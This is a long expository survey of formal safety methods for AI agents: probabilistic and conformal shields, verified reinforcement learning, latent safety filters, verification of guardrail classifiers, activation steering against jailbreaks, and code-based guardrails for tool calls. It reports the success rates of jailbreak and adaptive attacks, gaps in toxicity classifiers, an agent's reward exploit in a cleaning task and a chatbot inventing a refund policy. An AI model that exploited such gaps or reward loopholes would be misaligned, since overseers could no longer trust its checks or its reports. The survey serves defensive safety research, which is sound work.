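π(a | s) is the probability that the original policy chooses action a in state s, and π⁺(a | s) is the probability after shielding. P(safe | s, a) is the estimated probability that the action is safe. The denominator averages these estimates over all actions, weighted by π(a | s), so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the policy accelerates half the time and brakes half the time, and braking is certainly safe. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, so the shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22. The car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle about one time in five. The formula removes an action only if its estimated probability of being safe is zero. When every estimate is 0 or 1, the formula blocks the unsafe actions, as an ordinary shield would.

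Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the same estimates that the shield uses. If those estimates are wrong, the shield can make the policy less safe. For example, a car might swerve left or right with equal probability when the only obstacle is on the left and swerving left is certain to hit it. Suppose the network's safety estimates are wrong, at 90 percent for a left swerve and 10 percent for a right swerve. The shield then raises the probability of a crash from 50 to 90 percent, while safety as estimated by the network rises from 50 to 82 percent.

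Yang and colleagues tested their method on three simple games, using networks that were more than 99 percent accurate as sensors. Agents trained with the method committed 51 percent fewer violations than unshielded agents, and about 25 percent fewer than agents whose shield rounded each probability to yes or no. With perfect sensors the reductions were nearly the same, at 50 and 26 percent, so better handling of noise probably explains little of the advantage over the rounding shield. The method also penalizes unsafe choices during training, which may explain more of it.

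In the racing game, the blocking shield caused 18 percent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors correctly reported where the grass was but did not capture the car's inertia, so the shield lacked the information it needed to predict where the car would end up.

A probabilistic shield can look further ahead, but the computation time grows quickly. In a version of Pacman, evaluating the shield took 0.01 seconds for one step ahead, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four. Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30 percent.

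In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this computation by learning from experience how likely a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, is to stay safe. For any one way the manoeuvre could unfold, they multiply the safety probabilities of its steps, and the learned estimate is the average of this product over all the possible ways. In a simulated city, an agent that had learned these estimates in advance committed almost no violations on the larger of two maps.

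Those tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors. With imperfect sensors, multiplying the safety probabilities across steps would also compound their errors. If the shield calculates a 0.99 probability that each step is safe and the true probability is 0.97, then its estimate of the chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 82 percent, while the true chance is 54 percent.

### Acting safely in every state that remains possible

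Another way to handle unreliable perception is to check each action against several possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) first computes a shield as if the agent could always see its true state. It then alters the perception network to return a set of possible states instead of one best guess. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set.

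They tested this with a small simulated robot with a camera, which stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network had to distinguish 15 states, which combined five distances from the centre line with three headings. The agent could go straight, turn left or turn right. The team used a model of the network's errors to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 30 steps.

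The conformal shield generally made such failures less likely than an ordinary shield, which relied on the network's best guess. It also sometimes left the aircraft stuck, with no allowed action. If the set of possible states includes both "far left and pointing left" and "far right and pointing right", the first requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the shield blocks every action. Higher confidence requires larger sets, which contain more such conflicts. At 95 percent confidence the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield, but at 99 percent and above it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

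Getting stuck is a form of abstention, and how much harm it does depends on whether the system can safely stop. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for a person, but a car in the fast lane can't. The car's designer would have to show that there is a safe way to stop and include it among the car's actions.

Scarbro and colleagues also prove how risk adds up over a run when perception is perfect. Let λ be the highest risk that the shield accepts for a single action. An action's risk is the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, then:

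P(failure within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n

At λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound permits a 63 percent chance of failure. Many real systems would do much better, but no tighter bound holds for every system. Scarbro and colleagues describe one whose chance of failure equals the bound. It has one safe state and one action, which fails with probability λ each time. Looking further ahead does not improve the bound. To keep the chance of failure over 100 steps below 1 percent, λ must be about 0.0001. The strictest setting in the taxiing study was 0.1, for which the bound over 30 steps is 96 percent.

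This accumulation comes from small risks that the designer chose to accept, not from misperception. For a shield with imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues leave a bound on the whole run to future work.

### How the agent's own actions undermine the calibration

Even the 95 percent guarantee for the sets may fail once the agent starts moving. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. In the taxiing study, the calibration images came from a robot the team had placed at random. In use, the aircraft's position depends on its earlier turns, which depend on earlier readings and on what the shield allowed.

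Suppose the predicted set contains the true state 99.9 percent of the time near the centre line but only 80 percent of the time near the edge. If 5 percent of the calibration images come from the edge, the average is 98.9 percent. If a policy spends half its time near the edge, the average drops to about 90 percent, even with the same camera and network. The guarantee covers only the average, which depends on how often the agent visits each region.

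Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, respond by measuring perception errors separately for each true state. How often the network mistakes the left edge for the centre does not depend on how often the aircraft visits the left edge. Because the labelled images for each state are limited, they calculate an interval for each error rate instead of a single number. They use these intervals in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a version of the standard model in which the agent receives readings instead of seeing its state.

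The shield combines the intervals with the agent's past actions and readings to work out how likely each state could be. In a two-state example from the paper, the probability of state 1 is initially between 40 and 60 percent. The network then gives a reading that it produces 70 to 90 percent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 percent of the time in state 2. In the least favourable case, the new probability of state 1 is:

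0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

In the most favourable case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when the designer requires a 50 percent probability of safety and blocks it when the designer requires 60 percent.

This method also gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole run is safe. Let β be the probability of safety the designer requires at each step, and γ the lowest probability that a correctly allowed action keeps the system in the safe region. If the intervals contain the true error rates, which they do with a chosen confidence, the agent stays safe for n steps with probability at least (βγ)^n. Like the earlier bound, this one shrinks with every step. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound is only 36 percent over 20 steps of taxiing. In simulation, 66 to 73 percent of runs avoided failure, many only because the aircraft got stuck.

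Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on the taxiing task, using the setting that gave each the fewest failures. With the conformal shield, 12.5 percent of runs failed, 85.5 percent got stuck and 2 percent finished. With the interval shield, 32 percent failed, 46 percent got stuck and 22 percent finished. Neither result is good enough for steering an aircraft. The test assumed that the agent's behaviour did not disturb the calibration, so it did not measure the main advantage of the interval method. The interval method was too slow on the two largest of the study's four test problems, which had 82 and 344 states.

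Measuring error rates for each state does not help if those rates later change. For example, fog can make the network misread the left edge more often than it did in the labelled images. The guarantee then holds only if the new rate is still within the interval.

### When nobody knows the dynamics

The shields from the taxiing studies rely on a known model of what each action does. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement. They try each action many times in each state and calculate an interval for the probability of every possible next state. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals.

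It also handles accumulated risk differently, with a budget for the whole run instead of a limit on each action. Suppose the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of a violation. An action leads to a risky state at most 10 percent of the time, and even the safest plan from there fails 30 percent of the time. Otherwise, the action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid all risk. The action needs a budget of 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3), so the shield allows it. If the agent reserves only that 3 percent for the risky state and doesn't land there, it continues with a budget of about 2.2 percent. If the chance of reaching the risky state were 20 percent, the action would need 6 percent and the shield would block it. As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, the chance of a violation stays under 5 percent however long the run lasts.

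Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their robust shields met the required level of safety whenever they could be built, while shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often fell short when samples were few. The added safety came with lower rewards, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per run, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

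Sampling also can't show that something never happens. If 100 attempts produce no pressure surge, a 95 percent interval for the probability of a surge still extends to 3.6 percent. The team therefore assumed either that it knew which transitions were possible or that every possible transition had at least a known minimum probability.

The rule is still an exact LTL formula, and the method assumes a labelling function that correctly identifies, in each state, which facts in the formula are true.

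### What a shield against humiliation would need

A shield for the customer service company would need a label for whether the customer has been humiliated, and a model of what customers might write after each reply.

The model may matter less than the tank example suggests. An agent that can always pass the conversation to a person has a safe action in nearly every state, so in most conversations the shield would need to do little more than check the next reply, as a filter does. Planning ahead matters when a seemingly harmless step can lead to a state with no safe action. Suppose the agent asks a customer why a payment failed, in a thread that the customer's colleagues can read, and the customer answers that they are broke. A filter would have passed the question because it was polite, but handing the conversation to a person after the answer would not undo the disclosure.

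To block the question, the shield would need a model in which that answer is possible. A cautious abstraction has to include every answer a customer could give, so the shield might block nearly every question in a shared thread. The company could learn from past conversations which answers are likely, but the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs repeated samples of the same state, and conversations rarely repeat. The company would have to use a learned judge to group them into types, such as "shared thread, upset customer, question about billing", which would reintroduce the errors of an imperfect labelling function.

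The closest existing method learns both parts. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, train a network to predict future states and label each one safe or unsafe. Their shield simulates several futures for a proposed action and blocks it if too many contain a violation. This approach gives up formal guarantees. The shield stays off at the start of training, because an untrained network might label everything unsafe and stop the agent from gathering the experience needed to correct the network. The network still learns its labels from an accurate signal, at each step, of whether a violation has occurred.

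The company has no such signal for humiliation. It can collect its managers' opinions, but they disagree about some replies. The conformal shield guarantees that the true state is probably in the predicted set, and the interval shield counts errors separately for each true state. Both assume that a true state exists, but there may not be one when informed people disagree about a reply.

The company could instead define a violation as any reply to which at least one of its managers would object. Each past reply would then have a definite label, and a shield could learn to predict it, though any guarantee would cover only these managers' objections. The shield would also block more replies and pass more conversations to people. The company can estimate this increase before it builds anything by showing the managers a sample of ordinary replies and counting how many draw an objection.

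## Verified reinforcement learning: proving that a controller stays safe

The water tank's shield could work from a table because the tank has only 27 situations. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list every case, and the designer has to reason about the equations of motion instead. In verified reinforcement learning, the designer proves before training that a controller will stay safe for as long as it runs if it respects a certain condition. A program then checks the condition before each action.

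*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues at MIT and IBM, 2020) extended this approach to agents that see only images, with a system called Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL). Earlier systems had read the exact positions of objects from inside a simulator, which a real robot can't do.

### A proof about braking

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Its programs can set a value, choose between options, repeat, and let quantities change over time according to differential equations. If α is such a program, [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α. Hunt and colleagues need a proof of a statement of this form:

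init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here init describes the starting conditions, ctrl the controller's possible choices, and plant the physical motion. The star stands for any number of repetitions. The formula means that if init holds at the start, safe holds after any number of control and motion steps. A motion step may end at any moment, so the formula also covers every instant during the motion. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can prove such formulas.

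Their simplest example is a car approaching a fixed obstacle. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration a, where −B is full braking. It may choose a only if:

2B(x − o − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

x − o is the distance between the car and the obstacle, v is the speed, and ε is a margin for errors in perception. (The paper's printed equations of motion have the car driving away from the obstacle, apparently because of a sign error, but the condition is right for a car driving towards it.)

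Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, B is 5 and a is 2 metres per second squared, and T is 0.1 seconds. The right-hand side is 100 + 7 × 2.02 = 114.14. Dividing by 2B gives 11.414, so the car may accelerate only if it is more than about 11.4 metres, plus ε, from the obstacle. If it accelerates, it covers 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 metres per second in the tenth of a second before the controller can act again. It then needs another 10.2² / 10 = 10.404 metres to stop. The car would need 11 metres if it coasted for that tenth of a second, or 10 if it braked at once.

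To cover trips of any length, the proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. One that works here is that the car could still stop in time if it braked fully now. With ε = 0, a car 11.5 metres from the obstacle satisfies this. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, it has 10.49 metres left and needs 10.404 to stop, so the invariant still holds. The proof covers all speeds, distances and accelerations. As with the tank's shield, the controller can be a neural network.

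### From the proof to a check before each action

A method called ModelPlex turns the proof into a controller monitor, which approves a proposed action only if the proof covers it. For the car, the monitor does little more than evaluate the inequality, so the check is exact and takes almost no computation.

VSRL places an object detector in front of the monitor. The detector, a small neural network, serves as the labelling function by finding the safety-relevant objects in the image. Hunt and colleagues trained it on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background at random positions. If the agent proposes an action that fails the check, VSRL picks at random from the actions that pass. If it always substituted the same safe action, the unsafe action and its substitute would produce the same result, so nothing in training would discourage the agent from proposing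 the unsafe one.

The guarantee needs four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
2. The starting states are safe, and every state that the agent can reach through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
3. The model of motion includes every movement that can happen.
4. The model of the controller includes every effect that the agent's actions can have.

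Under these assumptions, Hunt and colleagues prove that every state the agent visits is safe, both during and after training. They also prove that an algorithm that would otherwise converge to the highest-reward policy will converge to the highest-reward safe policy. They compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard learning algorithm it builds on, in four simple simulated environments. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

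| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the Xs, avoid the Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, which the agent earns reward for cleaning up. The monitor blocks this exploit without any change to the reward function. Both agents did poorly on the last two tasks, so their similar rewards there are weak evidence that enforcing safety doesn't reduce performance.

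### What the perception margin covers

The theorem is about the positions that the detector reports, which are close enough to the true positions only if ε is at least as large as the detector's error. Suppose ε is 0.5 metres and the detector puts the obstacle 12 metres away. The monitor approves acceleration based on a distance of at least 11.5 metres. But if the detector is off by 2 metres, the true distance may be 10 metres, and the car then hits the obstacle even if it brakes fully a tenth of a second later.

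The margin has to cover the error in the estimated distance between the car and the obstacle. If the detector can misplace each of them by ε, the distance can be wrong by 2ε. That is probably why the braking example allows a perception error of only ε/2, although the general assumption allows ε.

If the detector misses an obstacle entirely, there is no reported position to compare with the true one, so no value of ε helps. Errors that change from one image to the next can also break the third assumption, because the model of motion has to fit the reported positions. If the detector is 30 centimetres off in one direction and then 30 centimetres off in the other, the car appears to jump in a way the equations of motion don't allow.

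Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That seems fair for their environments, where objects have a fixed size and scenes are visually simple. On a real road, showing that a detector never misses a pedestrian is much harder than the proof about braking.

### When the model of motion is wrong

The assumption about motion can fail too, but a program can often detect this. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use a model monitor, which checks after each step whether the equations allow the observed movement. Their agent starts with several candidate models, takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards any model that an observation contradicts. For example, if full braking might slow a car by 5 or by only 3 metres per second squared, the car must allow 16.7 metres to stop from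 10 metres per second. Once it has braked hard enough to rule out the weaker value, it can allow 10 metres. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is accurate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) combines proofs in the same logic with statistical inference.

A correct proof about a written model may not apply to the software meant to implement it. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car that respects certain conditions never hits the car ahead of it in a single lane, however long the trip. They then found that the "brake" action in the accompanying simulator didn't always brake. It lowered the target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. They had to train new networks with actions that matched the written description.

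Prebet and colleagues also tried to verify these networks directly, using a method from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). A program searches all inputs that satisfy the proof's invariant for one where the network's choice would fail the monitor, instead of checking each action during the drive. If the program proves that none exists, the network can drive without a monitor. Both networks failed. Analysing the first took 3.6 hours and led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment. Analysing the second, which was meant as an improvement, took 1.9 hours and led to 4,852 crashes. In the crash they illustrate, braking would have prevented the collision.

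### What can be proved about neural policies now

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature methods verify one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within a small distance of "obstacle straight ahead", and a program either proves that the policy never chooses "forward" for these inputs or finds a case where it does. Even this problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the policy's network.

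Proofs about whole trajectories are harder, because the program has to track every state that the policy could reach, and its estimates become more conservative with each step. The survey finds no standard benchmarks for these proofs. A third group of methods maps all the inputs for which a policy acts unsafely. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters), while approximate methods found about 90 percent of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. On a simple simulated moon landing, they found 75 to 77 percent of the unsafe region in 12 to 85 seconds.

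These policies are small networks that take a few numbers as input. Marzari and colleagues list Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, as an open problem, because the attention mechanism violates assumptions built into many verifiers and the input can be a history of any length. Learned safety certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", according to the survey, since somebody then has to verify the certificate.

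The customer service company's agent is probably a Transformer that reads conversations of any length, so these methods can't prove that it will never propose a refund above $500. This hardly matters for refunds, because the company can check each request exactly, but it has no exact check for humiliation.

### A margin for a value without a unit

For the humiliation rule, the company would need an equivalent of ε. In the car example, engineers can measure the true distance in metres, and a small error changes the stopping calculation only slightly. Text has no comparable distance. Removing "not" from "You are not stupid" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, point out that the small neighbourhoods used in proofs about images therefore have no clear meaning in text.

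Roboticists face a milder version of this problem with failures that are easy to recognize but hard to define, such as spilling the contents of a container. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot whose learned model of its surroundings compresses observations into a representation of 544 numbers. A classifier trained on this representation determines which states count as failures. Computing exactly which states lead to failure is intractable with that many numbers, so the method approximates the answer. Even an exact answer would apply only to the representation, which may omit something important.

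The best candidate for the role of ε is a measure of how much the representation omits. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, call it the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of all states that share one representation, and the defect is how far true safety can fall from a chosen reference state in the fiber to any other reachable state in it. If h(x) is the true safety of state x, φ(z) is the filter's score for its representation z, and D(z) is the defect, then:

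h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

This holds if the score never exceeds the true safety of the reference state. To keep the system safe over time, the filter also needs a margin for errors in predicting how the representation will change.

Suppose the company's agent sends the same sentence in a private chat and in a thread that the customer's colleagues can read, and the filter's representation doesn't record who is reading. If the sentence's true safety is 0.6 in the private chat and −0.3 in the shared thread, the defect is 0.9. The filter may score the sentence at most 0.6, so it could never guarantee that the sentence is safe. A representation that recorded the audience could separate the two cases and remove this defect.

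In some systems no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which a hidden quantity grows exponentially, making the system less and less safe while the representation stays constant. The filter's model predicts the representation perfectly, so checking its predictions doesn't detect the danger. No monitor that uses only the representation and the actions can distinguish this run from a safe one. A customer who becomes more and more distressed without showing it in writing would present a similar problem. If the hidden quantity decays, or the harm it can do has a limit, a finite margin can work.

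Calculating the defect requires a number for the true safety of each state. Nobody can measure that number for humiliation, and the company's managers would disagree about it for some replies. Yes-or-no labels don't help much, because the defect jumps to 1 as soon as one safe case shares a representation with an unsafe one.

In a later paper, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a substitute that needs only labelled examples. They group similar representations and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 30 of 100 acceptable replies are in such mixed cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least those 30 to block every harmful reply in the data. In a simulated navigation task, an encoder trained only on the safety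 labels had less overlap than two designs that relied on the robot's general-purpose model. The company could measure overlap the same way, but would first have to choose whose labels to use.

### Verifying a guardrail classifier

Another approach is to define harm through the representation and prove something about that definition. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes "semantic verification", which would show that a legal brief is sound or a diagnosis correct, from "computational verification", which shows that an output meets a stated specification, given inputs that may come from a learned model. Proofs about harm defined through the representation are computational verification.

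Kezins and colleagues applied this idea to guardrail classifiers, learned judges that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each converts a text into a long list of numbers, takes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. They ran 10,000 texts labelled as toxic through each classifier, treated each list as a point in space, and drew a box around the points. Then they calculated whether every point in the box would score above the threshold for "harmful".

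Only one corner of the box needs checking. Suppose the box covers two numbers, the first ranging from 1 to 3 with weight 2, and the second from 0 to 4 with weight −1. The total is lowest at the corner (1, 4), where it is 2 − 4 = −2, giving a score of 0.12. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the box contains a hole, a point that the classifier would pass although it lies in the region defined as harmful.

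A hole may not correspond to any real text. In this example, the toxic texts might all lie near (1, 0) and (3, 4), where the score is 0.88, and there may be no text that produces the point (1, 4). To reduce such empty corners, Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data and tried several smaller boxes around clusters. All three classifiers still had holes under every arrangement. The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions (Gaussian mixtures) to the points and calculated what share of the distribution would score above the threshold.

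| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score of a text labelled toxic | Share of the distribution above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% |

The lowest scores show that the holes are not just a result of the box's geometry. They also make the proof less informative. If any of the 10,000 points scores below the threshold, a box around all of them must contain a hole, and running the classifiers on the examples was enough to reveal this.

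The distributions are only approximations, so there can be known misses despite their certificates. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raises BERT's certified share to 100 percent, but at least one of the 10,000 texts scores 0.070 and would still get through.

The proof covers only the classifier's last step, from the internal numbers to the score, and not the much larger network that turns text into those numbers. Nobody can convert a hole back into a sentence. The box is also a poor definition of toxicity. For the Llama classifier, the single box contained only 23 percent of the held-out toxic examples, although the classifier separated toxic from harmless texts almost perfectly.

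The labels are open to dispute. In one of the low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, the user lists insulting stereotypes about women and the model answers with an irrelevant remark about articles from the Philadelphia area. A classifier that passes this exchange has missed a violation if the user's words count, but may not have if only the reply counts. Some raters in the DICES dataset disagreed with the expert labels for the same reason.

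### Steering with a learned barrier

A barrier function gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, the room left over after a full stop could serve as one. If b is the barrier and α a positive constant, the controller must keep b from falling faster than this:

db/dt ≥ −αb

The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If α is 0.5 and b is 0.2, b may fall by at most about 0.1 in the next step, then by 0.05, and so on, so b never reaches zero. If b is already negative, the same rule forces b to rise.

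Tran and colleagues apply this rule to a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for each token at a given layer. Their system, BarrierSteer, learns the barrier from answers labelled safe or unsafe. It labels every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening such as "Sure, here is". While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks each new hidden state. If the barrier is falling too fast, it makes the smallest change to the state that satisfies the rule. A formula gives this change directly, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method.

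Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on answers obtained with nine attack methods and tested them on new harmful requests with the same methods. They also tested them with an adaptive attack, which was not used in training and searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
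|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Steering works very well against the nine attacks and adds few refusals, though Qwen's score on maths problems fell by about half. The adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time against Gemma. Stronger steering makes that attack less successful but also makes the model less useful. At the strongest setting tested on Qwen, the adaptive attack succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but the model refused 77 percent of harmless prompts and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 percent.

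BarrierSteer can also combine barriers for different kinds of harm. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately, one for each risk category in a dataset, and merged them into one function that is positive only if all 14 are. This reduced Qwen's share of harmful answers from 22.8 to 0.9 percent. The company could therefore add a barrier against humiliation without retraining its existing ones.

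Their theorem concerns the learned barrier's score at one layer of the network over one step, and it assumes that a simple approximation describes how the hidden state changes in that step. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not link a positive score to harmless text, so the adaptive attack's 53 percent success rate against Gemma does not contradict it. The measured success rates also depend on a learned judge, a published classifier that labeled which answers were harmful.

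### A proof about the text itself

Proofs can also cover a model's written answers, if the user accepts a checker's verdict as the definition of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The checker can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

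Simple sampling gives a statistical bound on the probability of a harmful answer. If none of 1,000 answers is harmful, that probability is below about 0.53 percent, at the 99 percent confidence level used in the paper. But those samples can't show that the probability is above zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the search finds two harmful answers, with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001, the total probability of harm is at least 0.0005. The search uses the model's internal representation to predict where harmful answers are likely. The lower bound is still valid when these predictions are wrong, though it is less informative.

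This method can prove a lower bound on the probability that a model produces output the checker classifies as harmful, but it can't prove that the model is safe. To speed up the search, Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once part of an answer is harmful, no continuation can make it acceptable. This assumption holds for a list of banned words, but it can fail for humiliation, because a reply might open by repeating an insult that another employee used and then apologize for it. The company would then have to check only complete replies, which would slow the search.

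## Coded rules for tool-using agents

To issue a refund, the company's agent writes a tool call, such as "refund order 4417, $612", and ordinary software carries it out. A few lines of code in that software can inspect the call and refuse it. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, call such code a symbolic guardrail. They contrast it with a neural guardrail, a learned judge in the same position. They consider six kinds of symbolic guardrail, shown here with examples for an airline's agent.

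| Symbolic guardrail | Example |
|---|---|
| Validating a tool call | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this customer |
| Fixed format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of one the model writes |
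| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |

### Most benchmarks have no rule to check

Code can only enforce a rule that someone has written down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents, and 49 gave the agent no safety rules. One of those 49 expects the agent to refuse to forge a passport, although nothing in the agent's instructions puts safety above the user's request. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together, these two groups make up 85 percent of the benchmarks. Only seven benchmarks stated requirements that someone could verify, and the other five were too unclear to classify.

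Hong and colleagues tried to fill the gap by inferring rules from the answers marked correct in benchmarks, but those answers sometimes contradicted each other. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer counts as "qualified" in light of recent discussions. In another task, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both.

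Five of the seven benchmarks had rules that applied to every task, and all five tested agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. Such an agent has few tools, so someone can write down what each one must not do. This is much harder for a general assistant that can run any command on a computer. The review is better evidence about what researchers test than about what companies need. A business with a refund policy may already have clearer rules than most of these benchmarks.

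### How many rules code can enforce

For their second study, Hong and colleagues used the rules from two benchmarks, τ²-Bench (airline customer service) and CAR-bench (a voice assistant in a car). They also included MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records but had no safety rules, so they had language models write some, partly from an automated analysis of what could go wrong. They removed sentences that only gave information or asked for something outside the agent's control, then sorted the remaining 126 requirements by whether any of the six guardrails could enforce them.

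| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Validating tool calls was enough for about two thirds of the 93. Only five, all from the medical set, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more work to build. The rest needed just a fixed format, a confirmation step or a template.

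The 74 percent comes from three sets of rules, and for part of the medical set the researchers had explicitly asked the language model for verifiable rules, so the figure should not be read as an estimate for rulebooks in general. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules require expert knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Code could enforce those rules only after someone supplied that knowledge.

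The 33 requirements that code could not enforce were mostly of four kinds:

- Persona and style, such as a medical assistant staying neutral.
- Not making things up, such as an airline agent giving only information that came from the customer or its tools.
- Following a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.

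These rules are hard to enforce with code for different reasons. A required order of questions is precise, and is hard to check in code only because the steps happen in conversation instead of in tool calls. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two agents, so that the one that plans the trip can't start until the other has collected the customer's details. Whether the agent made something up usually has a definite answer too, though finding it requires comparing the reply with the records. Informed people can disagree much more about whether a reply was neutral, whether a customer's hint was an explicit request, or whether a reply broke the company's rule against humiliation.

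### What a narrower rule loses

The exact check that replaces the compensation rule matches only the word "compensation", so it raises a false alarm whenever a customer asks for compensation in other words. Adding phrases would help, but no list will include every way of asking.

The substitute also misses violations. The agent could write, "Reply 'compensation' and I'll send you a voucher." The airline wanted to prevent unprompted offers like this one, but the check passes once the customer types the word. The agent could also promise a voucher without calling any tool. Such promises can be expensive. Pitis and colleagues note that Air Canada was liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

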